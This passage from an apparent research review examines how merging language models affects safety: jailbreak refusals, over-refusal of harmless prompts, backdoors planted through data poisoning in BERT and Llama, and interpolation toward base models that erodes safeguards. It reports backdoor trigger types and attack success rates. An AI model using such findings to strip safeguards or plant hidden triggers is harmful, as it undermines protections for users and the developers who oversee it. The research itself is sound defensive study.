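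The protection also reduced the merged model's mathematical ability. Without the third step, the merged Mistral model answered 63% of the harmful requests and solved 72.9% of the GSM8K problems. With it, the model answered 16% and solved 50.3%. The chat model alone solved about as many, so on that test the merged model had gained almost nothing from the mathematics specialist.

LED-Merging's safety score is also hard to explain as preservation of its members' behaviour. If the two Mistral models failed independently, both would answer about 25% of the harmful requests (0.5475 × 0.46). The merged model answers 16%, so it would have to refuse some requests that both members answer, which averaging their margins cannot do. Either the members rarely failed on the same requests, or LED-Merging did more than preserve their behaviour.

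Relying on a single benchmark could be misleading here too. Combining the three 13-billion-parameter models with LED-Merging brought the HarmBench figure down to 4.0%, compared with 13.75% for combining only the chat and mathematics models. On SORRY-Bench the order reversed, with 17.1% for the three models and 11.8% for the two.

### Repairing a fine-tuned model layer by layer

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four chat models on GSM8K and tested them on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests. The share of these requests that Llama 2 answered rose from 5.0% to 27.8%.

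SafeMERGE repairs such a model by merging some of its layers with those of a safer model. The safer model comes from fine-tuning the same chat model on up to 2,500 examples of safe responses. To decide which layers need repair, the method compares the aligned chat model with the base model it came from:

```
V          =  aligned weights − base weights
C          =  V Vᵀ / size of V
similarity =  cosine of the angle between ΔW and CΔW
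```

ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to the layer. Multiplying it by C emphasises the directions in which alignment training had moved the weights. A low similarity means that fine-tuning moved the layer in other directions, so the method treats the layer as unsafe and replaces its update with a weighted average:

```
new update = α × fine-tuned update + (1 − α) × safe update
```

Layers with a high enough similarity stay as they were. Djuhera and colleagues compared this with a method that merges the whole fine-tuned model with the original chat model. The harmful response rates on DirectHarm were:

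| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on GSM8K | Whole-model merge | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 13.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 17.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 17.7% | 10.1% |

Merging whole models removed much of the damage in every case, which fits the prediction that averaging weakens a lapse found in only one member. For the Llama models, the rates after merging were much closer to the original model's than to the fine-tuned model's. Refusals mostly returned before the gains in mathematics were lost. The merged Llama 3.1 solved 77.1% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 73.8% before fine-tuning and 78.2% after. Qwen 2.5's score fell much further, from 77.0% to 65.7%.

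SafeMERGE did better on both measures, with GSM8K scores of 78.5% and 78.4% for those two models. But its donor was a chat model with additional safety training, whereas the whole-model merges used the original chat model. That is presumably why three of the four repaired models ended up safer than they had been before fine-tuning. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison how much of SafeMERGE's advantage came from choosing which layers to merge.

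Changing how layers are chosen gives better evidence for the selection method. When Djuhera and colleagues chose layers of Llama 3.1 by the distance between weights instead of the angle, the harmful response rate rose from 8.8% to 17.4% and GSM8K accuracy fell from 78.5% to 42.1%. The distance the weights had moved was a poor guide to whether they had become unsafe, which agrees with the earlier evidence that direction matters. Raising the similarity threshold caused the method to merge more layers, which made the model safer but worse at its task.

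Plain weighted averaging was also the most dependable way to combine the chosen layers. TIES worked for Llama 2 on GSM8K but failed for Llama 3.1 and both Qwen models. Thakkar et al. (2024), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-Offs in LLMs*, report a similar repair for Llama 3 specialists in medicine and finance. Merging in an alignment vector made them substantially safer, with little or no loss on tests of their specialist knowledge.

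### A safeguard that outlasts the average

A safeguard from one member does not always fade. In the merge of a prompt-grading model with a refusal model, Choudhary and colleagues used Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and tested it on jailbreaks, harmful prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They also counted how often each model answered harmless prompts:

| | Refuses jailbreaks | Answers harmless prompts | Mean of the two |
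|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.7% | 92.9% | 60.8% |
| Grading model | 0.8% | 100.0% | 50.4% |
| Refusal model | 88.0% | 73.8% | 80.9% |
| Plain average of the two fine-tuned models | 81.1% | 81.0% | 81.1% |

The merged model refused 81% of the jailbreaks, well above the 44% or so expected from averaging its members' refusal rates. One reason could be that the refusal training had changed the weights far more than the grading training had. A refusal model trained on less data refused 77.0% of the jailbreaks on its own but only 58.8% after the merge, losing a larger share of its effect than the model with stronger training. This supports the prediction that the strength of the training matters as well as the number of members.

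The grading model may also have done little to counteract refusal in the merged model. It had learned to output a harm rating, so its refusal rate of 0.8% does not mean that it helped with the other 99.2% of the jailbreaks. A member that had learned to comply with harmful prompts might have lowered the merged model's refusal rate much further.

Choudhary and colleagues also looked for the attention heads necessary for each skill. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that gather information from earlier tokens, and this model has 104. Of the 17 heads necessary only in the refusal model, 14 were still necessary in the plain average, compared with 13 of the 30 necessary only in the grading model. Keeping necessary heads was not enough to preserve the grading skill. Every merging method preserved at least 49% of the grading model's necessary heads, but no merged model graded more than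 12.9% of the prompts correctly, compared with 77% for the grading model.

### Refusing harmless requests

The last column of the table matters because a model can score well on harmful prompts by refusing almost everything. The plain average refused 6.9 points fewer jailbreaks than the refusal model but answered 7.2 points more of the harmless prompts. By the mean of the two measures, merging did not weaken the safety behaviour. It made the model less likely to refuse both kinds of prompt, and a test with only harmful prompts would have recorded this as a loss of safety.

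*SLIM* (2026) uses the same mean to check a comparison of 11 merging methods. The researchers gave the 54 resulting models 749 harmful and 940 harmless prompts. A model that refuses every prompt would score 100% on the harmful prompts but 50% on the balanced measure, the same as a model that refuses nothing. The choice of safety measure can affect which method looks best. On Llama, the paper's own method, also called SLIM, ranked first when the overall average included refusals of harmful prompts and third when the researchers left safety out.

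*Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) reports that existing merging techniques failed to resolve the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and argues for more control over which parameters these techniques combine.

### Planted backdoors

Backdoors provide a clearer test of what merging does to a trait that only one of the models has. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give an attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a trigger. The trigger almost always works in the backdoored model and has no effect on the others, so researchers can measure exactly how much of the backdoor's effect merging removes.

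Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, trained copies of BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive. They gave five copies different backdoors by corrupting 20% of the training data, and left another copy clean. The table gives the share of triggered reviews that each model classified as the attacker wanted:

| Trigger | Backdoored model | Average with the clean model | Average of all five backdoored models | Average of all six | Clean model |
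|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| An inserted sentence | 100.0% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| A sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Substituted synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words typical of one class | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

The clean model's rates are above zero because it misclassifies some of these reviews anyway. The rates for the average of all six models were within about 11 points of the clean model's on every trigger, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews was about 93%, as high as any member's.

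The fourth column shows that averaging can suppress backdoors even when every model has one, as long as the backdoors differ. The average largely ignored all five triggers because each backdoor was present in only one model. A backdoor shared by all five should have survived, as the shared shortcut did in Zaman and colleagues' experiment.

Arora and colleagues averaged the model containing the rare-word backdoor with clean models trained on other kinds of review. With one clean model, the attack succeeded between 78.0% and 99.5% of the time, depending on the model used. With two, it succeeded between 22.3% and 53.8% of the time, and with three, 13.1%. Longer training also made a backdoor harder to remove. When the backdoored model had trained for nine epochs and the clean one for three, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time, much more often than with the other combinations of training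 lengths. Both results support the prediction that a trait's survival depends on how strong it is, how many members have it, and which other members are in the merge.

TIES can keep one member's change in full, yet it removed the backdoors about as well as plain averaging when the members had trained on the same task data. Mean attack success rates were 22.8% for TIES and 23.1% for plain averaging. When the clean models came from other review collections, TIES removed the backdoors less effectively than plain averaging.

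The results carried over to larger models. Merging reduced the success rate of the rare-word attack to 7% for Llama 2 and 5% for Mistral, both in versions with 7 billion parameters. These were still classification tasks, though the paper also reports removing backdoors from instruction-tuned models taken from a backdoor-detection competition.

A safeguard that only one model has, such as refusing to discuss a particular danger, could disappear just as thoroughly when that model is merged with five others that lack it.

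### Averaging with a model from before preference training

A developer can also average a model with an earlier version of itself, saved before it was trained to follow human preferences. Developers usually do this to recover abilities that preference training weakened, a loss known as the alignment tax.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin and colleagues took OpenLLaMA-3B, a small language model they had already taught to follow instructions, and trained it to give helpful and harmless answers. In each round, the model generated several answers to every prompt, a reward model scored them, and the team fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension. Its common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined too.

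Averaging the weights from before and after this training recovered some ability but gave up some reward. This trade-off was better than with nearly every alternative, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, and training with LoRA. Averaging also did better on two of three benchmarks than mixing pretraining data back in, even with up to four times as much pretraining data as preference data.

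Lin and colleagues explain this with the same simplified network that they used for shared features. Suppose each model relies on n weak features, n_o of which both models use, and each feature fails with probability p. Averaging models trained for similar tasks then gains more than averaging models trained for unrelated ones, by:

```
F( (1 − p) × √(2n² / (n + n_o)) )  −  F( (1 − p) × √n )
```

The function F rises from 0 to 1 and converts the strength of the evidence into accuracy. If two models each use n features and share n_o of them, their average behaves as if it had 2n² / (n + n_o) independent features. When each model uses 20, that number is 40 if they share none, about 27 if they share ten, and 20 if they share all of them, so averaging gains nothing in the last case. Averaging models for unrelated tasks also gains nothing, because one model's features carry no information about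 the other's task.

A network's lower layers handle things most tasks need, such as word meanings, so the theory predicts that averaging will help most there. The team divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, keeping the preference-trained weights in the other two. Averaging the lowest block raised both the reward and the scores on the other tasks, so over some range there was no trade-off. The other blocks showed different patterns.

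This led to a method that gives each block its own mixing ratio. It searches for the combination of ratios with the highest reward while holding their mean fixed to limit how much the model forgets. Three blocks worked slightly better than six or nine, probably because more ratios made it easier to overfit to the reward. On Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, the method raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. GPT-4 chose the model's answers over a reference model's 9.3% of the time, up from 8.1%.

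These results show that a model can keep the qualities its reward model scores highly while recovering other abilities. They are weak evidence about refusals, because the reward and the win rate are averages that mostly reflect answer quality, and a small increase in harmful answers would barely change them.

### One tenth of the way back to the base model

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, did include safety tests. They interpolated between instruction-tuned models and their base models, which had no instruction or safety training. Their main method, SLERP, follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. The two paths differ little when the weights are close, and in Choudhary and colleagues' merges, both methods gave results within half a point of each other.

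The researchers measured safety in two ways. ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting implicit hate speech, gave a score for which higher is safer. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with questions, so a higher score means that the model knows more. The results for Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters included:

| Share of the instruction-tuned model | ToxiGen | WMDP | Following instructions | General knowledge and reasoning |
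|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.41 | 42.35 |
| 0.4 | 43.3 | 58.6 | 40.67 | 44.25 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.45 | 43.22 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.16 | 41.43 |
| 1 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.08 | 39.82 |

Moving the weights a tenth of the way back toward the base model removed about two thirds of the ToxiGen improvement but lowered the instruction-following score by less than one point. For Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, the same step lowered the ToxiGen score from 82.8 to 58.1, below the base model's 60.3. The Gemma mixture that did best on general knowledge and reasoning scored no better on ToxiGen than the base model. A developer who chose a mixture by accuracy alone would have lost the whole ToxiGen gain, and the other scores would not have shown the loss.

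Dilution of this kind would normally be gradual. In the earlier example, where a safeguard worth +8 opposes a tendency worth −4, keeping 90% of the safeguard leaves a margin of +3.2, and keeping 81% leaves about +2.5. So either the models' margins on this test were small, or something else affected the scores. Gemma's score was exactly 43.2 for the base model and for the first three mixtures, with shares of 0.1 to 0.3. This would happen if these models gave the same answer to every question in a classification test. The fall in the score may reflect a change in how the models answer ToxiGen's questions more than a change in how toxic their own writing is.

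The WMDP scores stayed within a few points of each other, as the theory predicts for a trait that both models share. Instruction tuning had not removed the hazardous knowledge, so there was nothing for averaging to restore. Averaging seems to have improved this knowledge slightly, as it did general knowledge. Gemma's mixtures reached 58.8, more than two points above either original, and Qwen's reached 62.5, compared with 60.8 and 58.4 for the originals.

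Hu and colleagues argue that merging with a public base model creates no new risk, because no mixture is less safe than the base model. Their figures do not quite support this, since all nine Qwen mixtures scored slightly below the base model on ToxiGen and most scored slightly above it on WMDP. A larger problem is that a merged model follows instructions far better than the base model, so the same knowledge could be much more useful to someone who wanted to misuse it, and neither test measures whether a model refuses to help.

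### The missing output ensemble

None of these merging experiments tested an output ensemble of the same models on the same harmful prompts. Without that control, they can't show whether averaging the weights caused a failure. The bound on WizardLM and its programming partner suggests that averaging did cause the failure for that pair, but it is not a direct measurement.

Song and Zheng mention a 2026 analysis by Lotfi and colleagues of the trade-offs between ensembling, merging and routing (sending each input to a suitable specialist), but do not describe it as a study of safety.

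*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. It mixes an aligned model's logits into those of a less safe model during generation. Llama 3.1 8B, the less safe model, initially refused 17.5% of AdvBench requests. A search over possible openings raised this to 30.4%, and mixing the logits for only the first three tokens raised it to 92.7%. Mixing beyond six tokens added little, so most of the effect came from how the answer began.

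The mixing weight mattered less than we might expect. Refusals had already levelled off at a weight of 0.5, where the combined models refused 94.4% of the requests. A safeguard that only one of two models has can evidently survive an equal mixture of their outputs if it is strong enough in the first few tokens. The tendency to refuse harmless requests also carried over, with these refusals rising from 5.6% to 40.0% on one test and from 11.0% to 22.3% on another.

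The method mixes model outputs, but it also searches over openings and stops mixing after a few tokens, so it is not a plain output ensemble. It is designed for models that divide text into tokens differently, and such models do not generally have matching weights to average.
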